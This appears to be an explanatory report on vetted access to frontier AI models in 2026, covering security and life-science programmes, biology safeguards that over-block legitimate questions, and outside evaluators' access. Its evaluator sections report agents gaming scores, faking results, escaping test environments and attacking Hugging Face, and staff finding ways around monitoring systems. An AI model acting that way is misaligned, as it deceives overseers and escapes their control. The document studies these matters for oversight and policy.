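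Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, says in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test new defences. She warns that a broad nationality rule can slow patching and split up teams that include foreigners. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Some of these executives worked for Glasswing partners such as Google, so they were not neutral.

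The order was meant to keep foreigners out, but it also took access away from some of the US government's own defenders. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) could no longer use Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An unnamed US official told a journalist at The Economist that the agency's red teams had used Mythos through Glasswing to test internal networks. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still have earlier versions.

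At companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software, a coding tool or automated agent could call the newest model without anyone choosing it, and a foreign employee could use that tool without knowing which model was behind it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to find every such connection to the model and be ready to block or reroute it. Switching to another model keeps the work going, but a bank may first have to test the replacement and check that its rules allow it.

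### Partners outside the United States

Anthropic had been adding foreign partners until just before the order. On 1 June, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced roughly 150 partners without naming them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA were among the organisations that received access. Information Age reported in early June that Anthropic was giving Mythos to Australia's cyber defenders.

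ENISA lost its access after the order, according to heise online, which cites Bloomberg. It had been a partner for less than two weeks. Its case may also show that having Mythos Preview did not protect every partner from losing access, but it is unclear whether ENISA ever had that version or why it lost access.

Some American companies also restricted access at their foreign offices. JPMorgan Chase, a Glasswing launch partner, cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models. The bank restricted access by location, whereas the order restricted it by nationality. A location rule is much easier to enforce, because a company knows where its offices are but may not have a current record of every contractor's citizenship.

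Axios describes allies whose cyber capabilities were "stunted by the loss". While the order was in force, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. The US order barred citizens of the other four members from one of the strongest tools for dealing with those threats.

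The return of Fable 5 in July only partly helped foreign defenders, because its classifiers divert much security work to a weaker model. Foreign defenders waited longer for access to Mythos. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some verified US organisations until Anthropic rebuilt its programme in October. A forum post is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that its international partners were still waiting. If the post is accurate, foreign defenders had only Mythos Preview or public models for almost four months.

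### Applying from abroad now

Since October, foreign organisations have been able to apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic sets no nationality requirement for Defense Access or Red Team Access. It accepts passports and national identity cards, and it recognises accreditations for testing firms that include CHECK, a British government scheme. A bank in Kenya or an emergency response team in Japan should therefore be able to apply for Defense Access on the same terms as its American counterpart and, if approved, use the same Mythos 5.2.

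The same written terms can produce different results for applicants in different countries. Anthropic is concerned that someone could force an applicant to hand over its access, and this may count heavily against even honest companies in countries whose governments can demand such help. The published rules do not show how often foreign applicants succeed.

The joint review with the US government makes Specialized Access harder to get from abroad. Suppose a European grid operator wants its red team to attack the systems that balance the power supply. Its application has to list the planned activities that Red Team Access blocks, and that list could reveal much to a foreign government about how Europe protects its electricity. Anthropic says only that it conducts the review "in collaboration with" the US government. It does not say which agency takes part, what that agency sees or whether it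 can veto an applicant. The operator might reasonably settle for Red Team Access and do the blocked work by hand.

Glasswing members are exempt from this review only for the models they already used. A foreign member that had Mythos Preview but never received Mythos 5 may therefore still need the government's agreement to use newer models at that level.

American public bodies can also use Mythos 5.2 through a service on Amazon's government cloud that is closed to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), US citizens operate the infrastructure, and approved customers can use the model there with data covered by US arms export rules. This restriction is easier to justify than the one in June, because it protects American military data and takes nothing away from defenders elsewhere.

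### Whether the government should have a say

A government can know things about an applicant that a company cannot. Anthropic can check that a testing firm exists and has certified staff, but an intelligence agency may know that the firm works for a foreign military. The developer also earns money from each customer it admits, while the public bears much of the damage if it admits the wrong one. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

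Much of the dispute is about how the government decides who gets access. Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that in June the government did not reveal how it would vet organisations or on what grounds it would admit them. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that nobody knew why some companies were on the list and everyone else was not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

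Unpublished criteria are especially troubling when the government is already in a dispute with the developer. In March, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down over limits on military use of its models. The dispute did not necessarily cause the June order, but without published reasons outsiders have no good way to rule it out. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expects companies under such a system to compete for officials' favour instead of building better tools.

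A legal expert told Bloomberg Government that the order might also discourage developers from cooperating with government testing, since the results could be used against them. Anthropic instead offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for government research. But Anthropic had a strong reason to be helpful because its best models had just been shut down, so its offer is weak evidence of what other developers would do voluntarily.

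A further objection is that an American company the government turns down can complain to its representatives in Congress, while a hospital in Finland has no comparable influence. The US government may also want to keep an advantage over other countries, which is a separate aim from keeping the model away from attackers. Brad Medairy of Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, calls the discovery of vulnerabilities a US advantage that is important to maintain. Keeping that advantage makes sense for spying but much less for defence, because Americans and Finns use much of the same software, and a flaw that the Finnish hospital finds and reports can lead to a patch for both.

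Nationality is a poor test of whether someone is an attacker. The June order excluded a Canadian programmer working for an American company but would not have excluded an American criminal. The October rules are better because the government reviews applicants individually and, as far as the published rules show, does so only for the most dangerous tier. They would be fairer still if the government published its criteria, gave reasons for refusals and had a deadline for its decisions.

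## Life scientists and biodefence groups

The US government helps review applicants for only the top tier of Anthropic's security programme, whereas Anthropic developed its whole biology access programme with the government. Both Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their strongest biology capabilities from ordinary users, because biological defences take longer to build than software patches and a mistake is much harder to undo.

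### Why biology differs from software

Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks if they find it before an attacker does, but drugs and vaccines against a spreading pathogen take longer to develop. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), a new drug in the United States takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the discovery of a biological target to approval. Vaccine developers can move faster in an emergency. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, aims to develop them within 100 days, but an outbreak would still have that time to spread.

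AI has not yet removed the slowest steps in developing drugs and vaccines. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted in April that no fully AI-designed drug had passed phase 3 trials, the large trials on patients that usually come before approval. A head start of a few months therefore helps a vaccine developer less than it helps a browser maker. This is a reason to give biodefence groups access early and to keep the most dangerous capabilities from everyone else for longer.

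An attack also takes more work in biology than in cybersecurity. An exploit works as soon as someone runs it, but a would-be bioterrorist has to make the pathogen, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. This gives defenders a chance to stop an attack outside the AI model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences.

Biologists are easier to vet in one respect, because most of them work for institutions that already supervise risky research. Many laboratories have a biosafety committee that reviews experiments, and a laboratory may need a licence to handle dangerous organisms. An AI developer can ask for evidence of this supervision, which a freelance bug hunter could not provide. But biosafety committees mostly review physical experiments, so they may never see work done entirely on a computer.

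The content of a request often reveals little about its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Gene therapy has the same problem because it often uses a modified virus to carry genes into a patient's cells. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of such a virus's shell. The company considered the results promising for gene therapy but warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

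### What happens to an ordinary user's question

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the company deliberately blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. Classifiers sent them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that also received risky security requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused nearly 100 per cent of the biology and cybersecurity questions set by Vals AI, a testing company. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions.

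Researchers were especially angry that Anthropic planned to make some of these switches without telling the user. The company dropped that plan and agreed to show an alert, according to pharmaphorum. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, complained that the safeguards would obstruct people working on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic defended the broad block on the grounds that it allowed an earlier release. Its assessments suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help unavailable elsewhere, and a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer. People could use the model for other work in the meantime, but the decision hurt biologists most.

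By August, the company had made the classifier more precise. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates permitted biology from protected biology, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the rules. The classifier still has a safety margin, so it blocks some questions that are very probably harmless. Blocked requests now go to Claude Opus 5.

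Anthropic has described the improvement in two ways. In August, it said that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model in its own tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says that the safeguards fire 85 per cent less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covers all biology requests that the classifier diverts, including those from professional researchers.

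If the August figure is correct and the mix of questions stayed the same, at least 85 per cent of the original blocks stopped questions that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer. A patient who wants help with a blood test should notice a large difference, but a virologist may notice hardly any, because the classifier still diverts professional work on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

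Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no failure rate. A classifier can always produce fewer false alarms if it is allowed to miss more dangerous requests, so the 85 per cent is an improvement only if the failure rate stayed low.

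Sending risky questions to a weaker model also protects less as the weaker models improve. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, while Opus 5.5, without safeguards, scored 82.6 per cent. If a future Fable model passes risky questions to an Opus model this good, protection will have to come mainly from the Opus model's own safeguards.

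### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Biologists who need more than this can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. It offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, much as the Cyber Verification Program does for security. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in August. Other researchers in biology and chemistry could then use only Opus models for professional work.

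The company announced this limit together with an offer of 10,000 subscriptions for scientists. Standard subscriptions are free for a year, and larger ones cost $15 a month. The head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory can apply and then add the rest of the team. A laboratory that studies snake venom could therefore use Claude for free, but the strongest public model would still pass its questions about toxins to a weaker one.

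In September, Anthropic said the programme was open to professionals if the safeguards interrupted their research and development. But only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on admitting others in the US and abroad. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, and the product page no longer listed a restriction to US organisations, though this does not show that Anthropic has admitted any foreign laboratories.

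The government's exact role is also unclear. Anthropic says it developed the programme and enrolled the first participants "in partnership with the US government", but it doesn't say in the announcement whether officials approve each laboratory or only advised on the rules. If officials do approve each laboratory, a foreign vaccine institute may have to send its research plans to the US government. The announcement also doesn't list the credentials a biologist needs, whereas a penetration-testing firm can look up which certificates Anthropic accepts.

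Members get safeguards designed for professional research, but all other safeguards stay in place, so a biologist in the programme gets no extra help with hacking. The usual 30-day data retention may worry a drug company whose unpublished molecules are its most valuable property. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would solve this problem once it is available. Anthropic offers an exemption until then, but has mentioned it only for members of the security programme.

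Some researchers may not need the programme. In July, Anthropic offered grants for work on rare diseases and said projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Such exemptions would help researchers whose work the company has already chosen to support.

Anthropic also has a growing business interest in the field. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme* reports that the company has a laboratory near San Francisco, plans early research on drugs that others find unprofitable, and bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, but a small biotechnology firm that applies for Mythos may still be describing its plans to a future competitor. Anthropic could address this concern by publishing its criteria and keeping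 the staff who review applications separate from its drug researchers.

### OpenAI's access for laboratories

OpenAI has a separate model for biology as well as looser safeguards on its general models. The table compares these routes with Anthropic's programme.

| Programme | What approved users get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Life science professionals |
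| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | General models for approved biology work | Organisations |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind programme | A model built for life science research | Organisations |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Selected institutions with a service agreement |

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind in April as a preview for US business customers, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access since 11 September. OpenAI tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's predictions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts, and the sequences it wrote ranked around the 84th. These ranks come from the best of ten attempts, so a single attempt would probably rank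 lower. On LABBench2, a test of research tasks, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on only six of 11 tasks.

An organisation that wants GPT-Rosalind must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, supervise its staff and protect its accounts. In *Request access*, the application form from the preview, OpenAI asks for a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. Only staff with an approved need may use the model, and the person who submits the form must pass a government ID check. OpenAI relies heavily on the laboratory to watch its own scientists, which makes sense because the laboratory knows who they are and what they should be working on.

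The terms for the general models make this responsibility more explicit. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the uses in their approved application, which can include vaccines, diagnostics, public health and biosecurity. The proposed research must also fit the institution's mission. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend customers without a refund.

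Customers must also cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. The clause gives laboratories a strong reason to guard their accounts, but it could deter a small nonprofit that could never pay for the damage from a biological attack. A large drug company has lawyers and insurance to handle that risk.

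Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the models may give approved users more detail on dual-use subjects but still block answers connected with weapons. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety controls, security and intended use. Institutions have to request an application from their OpenAI account representative, so those without an existing contract cannot easily apply.

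### Which biodefence groups have access

OpenAI has announced access to GPT-Rosalind for groups that work on vaccines and DNA screening. It began Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). The program pays for vetted developers to use the model and helps them launch their tools. It is open to qualified applicants from any country.

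OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names one DNA-screening developer, Fourth Eon Biosecurity. Its software is designed to predict what a DNA sequence would do, so it could catch a dangerous design that does not closely match any known pathogen. DNA screening is a good use of vetted access because a screening company has to understand dangerous sequences to recognise them, and its work can protect people who never use the model.

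OpenAI is giving CEPI access to support its 100-day vaccine goal, including work related to an Ebola outbreak that was under way at the time. OpenAI had already named the vaccine maker Moderna as a customer in April. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is working with OpenAI on how AI could help find treatments for new biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes for treatments and to study emerging threats.

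No public evidence shows that a specialist outbreak-detection group has access. OpenAI says that early detection is one of the purposes of Rosalind Biodefense and that the first participants' work covers it, but does not name a group whose main job is to spot outbreaks. OpenAI has also extended access to US and allied government teams, which may use the model for early warning systems. Anthropic did not name the first members of its programme, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them work on biodefence.

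Most of the evidence also concerns plans rather than results. Fourth Eon's chief scientist said the company was "excited to test" the model, and OpenAI described only what the Johns Hopkins laboratory intends to do with it. Neither statement shows that anyone is safer yet, which is unsurprising because the programme began in May and biological defences take a long time to develop.

The most concrete result comes from Anthropic's own research, in which Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. One target was a protein on the Nipah virus, which can kill people. Anthropic says its best design attached ten times as strongly as the best competition entries, but for Nipah that comparison includes only entries aimed at the same part of the protein. An entry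 aimed at another part did about as well as Anthropic's. A protein that attaches to a virus could be the start of a treatment, although most of the 10 to 15 years of drug development would still lie ahead.

### Biological models that anyone can download

Anthropic got these results by giving Mythos free, open-source tools for designing proteins and predicting how they fold. Many such tools are specialised AI models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Vetting the users of Mythos or GPT-Rosalind limits who can get skilled help in running these tools, which matters most to people who could not run them alone, but it does not control who has the tools.

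Vetted access to a model can also improve open tools for everyone. Mythos 5.1 made seven open biological models run 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast with the same results, and Anthropic plans to publish the improvements. Academic laboratories can rarely afford this kind of engineering, but the improvements will also benefit anyone who uses the same models with bad intentions.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit that also works on biological risks, has proposed a managed access framework for biological AI tools. Under the framework, developers would match the restrictions on each tool to its risk. A tool that could do little harm can stay open, while the developer of a more dangerous one should decide who has a legitimate need for it and how they may use it. The framework is also meant to avoid shutting out scientists who have less money or work at less famous institutions.

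Managed access is harder for the makers of these tools than for OpenAI or Anthropic. A small university team may be able to publish a model but not to check every applicant's identity, run a secure service for years and watch for misuse. Scientific culture also favours publishing models so that others can check and improve them. The framework would therefore be much more practical if a shared organisation hosted risky models and vetted their users for many laboratories.

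Developers can also try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous information out of its training data. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, and its partners did this with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA that can write new sequences. They published the model's weights but had excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. As they intended, the model performed poorly on these viruses. This also makes it less useful for predicting how a human virus might change or designing a vaccine against it.

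In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) gave Evo 2 some of the ability it had lacked by training it further on viruses that infect humans. The result shows that, after release, anyone with the right data and skills can weaken the protection that the missing knowledge provided. It does not show that the altered model could design a dangerous pathogen, because the researchers used only computer tests and did not make a virus.

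Leaving data out of training is still harder to undo than a trained refusal, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge instead of just removing a behaviour. How much harder depends on how easily they can find the data. Axios reports that over 100 researchers from several countries want stricter limits on the use of sensitive biological data in AI training. Such limits would be most effective for unpublished data. They would do little about virus genomes already in public databases, and stricter rules on those databases could slow the researchers who track outbreaks.

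### How much AI helped beginners

The case for these restrictions depends partly on whether AI helps people do dangerous work in a real laboratory. Written tests cannot settle this, because someone may understand a procedure and still fail to carry it out. The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 beginners used either AI models or only the internet to attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

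AI did not help more people complete the main set of tasks. About four people succeeded with AI (5.2 per cent) and about five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people perform worse, but with so few successes, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, though these differences could also be due to chance.

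The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about the models that developers now restrict. Fable 5 appeared about a year later, and Anthropic says it can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. A newer model might identify mistakes that the earlier ones missed or explain a failed experiment better. But if beginners fail mainly because they lack hands-on practice, it might make no difference. Only another laboratory trial with current models could show which is true.

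The trial also leaves out the people Anthropic worries about most. The company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, and such programmes employ trained scientists. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran a tabletop exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. This is closer to a skilled attacker's situation, but participants in a tabletop exercise don't have to make experiments work in a laboratory.

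## AI safety researchers and outside evaluators

Most of the penetration testers and virologists in these programmes need a model that refuses less. Safety researchers often need deep access, meaning access to more than a model's prompts and answers. Asking a model whether it deceives its users cannot settle the question, even if the model never refuses to answer.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early case for giving auditors more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They argued that auditors also need the model's weights and internal workings, as well as information about how the developer trained and tested it. A few months earlier, in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) had suggested a compromise between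 secrecy and publication, in which outside researchers get only the access their work requires, so that dangerous abilities don't spread further than necessary.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for any informative audit, because they show how a system behaves and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. They may be enough to find out whether a chatbot gives racist answers, and the case for deep access depends on questions that outputs cannot answer.

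### What each kind of access makes possible

Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers can use them to investigate whether a model that gives a false answer holds the true one internally. This would help them tell a lie from a mistake, which look the same in the output.

Safety researchers and outside evaluators who can fine-tune a model can test whether a correction lasts. For example, a model may stop flattering its users after safety training but start again when its developer trains it for something else. Researchers can test this directly by doing that further training and checking whether the flattery returns.

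Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show users only a summary. The full text can reveal whether a good result was obtained honestly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe AI agents that ran the same model repeatedly, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. Someone who saw only the score might have mistaken a lucky result for progress.

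Testing a model without safeguards shows how much it could help an attacker who got past them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave one group a version of Claude without safeguards and another group only basic internet resources. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. With the ordinary Claude, the trial would mostly have measured how often the model refuses. The institute found no such trial at the six other developers it examined, and outsiders could not run one on those developers' closed models without permission.

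Researchers can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training, to investigate when the model began to cheat and which part of the training came just before. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* recommends sharing checkpoints with outsiders for this kind of study.

All of this is risky to share. The vetted programmes try to keep models without safeguards from attackers, and evaluators are targets themselves. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) advises against letting security concerns impede safety-critical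 evaluations. One way to address both concerns is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises and machines, as they do in the newest arrangements.

### From finished models to internal records

Government institutes were among the first outsiders to get models early. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November. In February 2025, the US institute authorised the company Scale AI to test models on its behalf, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* still lists the British institute and the US institute's successor among its outside testers. But early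 access to a model does not automatically include its training data or records of what it did inside the company.

METR gradually got more of this internal evidence. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, METR received the unredacted text, a draft of an internal review and written answers, and it interviewed key staff. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

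Practical tests are better evidence that deep access helps evaluators find problems. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Nobody could have run these tests from an ordinary account, because the monitoring systems are not part of any product.

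The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why internal records matter. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. An evaluator who tested only products before launch would not have seen it.

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July and reports that the investigators spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI had originally allowed two days. The three investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to have "significantly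 worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said the agents' findings often missed key details or were wrong.

The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark. Lack of time therefore seems to have limited them more than redaction did. They also worked mainly from what the agents had already done. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators can learn from a log that an agent broke into a server, but they have a better chance of finding out why if they can run the agent again under slightly different conditions. METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions,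 escaped test environments or faked results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Neither had settled what evaluators could publish. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks.

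The table shows the main arrangements at the end of November.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, mostly with pre-approved staff |
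| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with pre-approved models, documents and staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

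METR has the most freedom at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing the removed material. The access excludes model architecture, and this limit could still matter if, for example, a new design made a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

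Anthropic is building three levels of access for evaluators, separate from its tiers for security work. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is at the third level, with employee-like access and publishing rights similar to those at the second. This order makes sense as a way to build trust, but it lets the company block criticism from the evaluators it trusts least.

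OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Access to checkpoints and training data goes well beyond what a black-box auditor gets. The assignments are narrow, though, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's will be narrower than METR had proposed.

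The rules on talking to employees drew the sharpest complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

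Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but makes interviews much less useful for problems that nobody wrote down.

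Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot judge who is right, but the fear alone would make honest interviews harder to get.

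Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the assessors can talk only to approved staff about one training run, and employees rarely work under such limits.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, which rules out holding equity in the developer or depending on it financially. METR meets this requirement fairly well. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access and computing, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August.

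The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do the work well, but a harsh report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as the evaluation contract.

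Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to technical help than to an audit, because its findings go mainly to the people building the models. This arrangement could make the models safer sooner than a public report would, but it gives the public less reason for confidence.

METR's record is some evidence that evaluators can depend on a company for access and still criticise it. METR published the weaknesses in both companies' monitoring. In November it published a review of how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's development work. NPR reports that the review led to calls for new regulation. But the evidence is one-sided, because the public hears only from evaluators that a developer has given access.

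### Researchers without a contract

Most safety researchers will never work inside an AI developer. They use ordinary accounts, and their work can look like misuse, since testing a safeguard means trying to break it. The developer may close their accounts or, in the worst case, sue them.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which developers would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing the developers' models in good faith, provided they disclose what they find responsibly. A follow-up proposal in 2025 called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes at the developers, and a way to pass reports to everyone whose models might share the flaw.

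The idea of protecting AI evaluators comes from computer security, where legal protection and paid rewards for reporting flaws are well established. Many speakers at a workshop in October 2024 agreed that AI evaluators need similar protection, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). The speakers included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but taking part did not commit their employers to anything. The access that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in late 2026 goes to evaluators they select, so it does not help other researchers, such as a doctoral student who loses an account halfway through an experiment.

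A safe harbour would be easy for developers to offer because it requires no new access. The main difficulty is that an attacker can also claim to be doing research. Developers could limit the safe harbour to researchers who register beforehand and report their findings, which would make it a light form of vetting. These researchers would still have only black-box access, or whatever else the developer sells to everyone.

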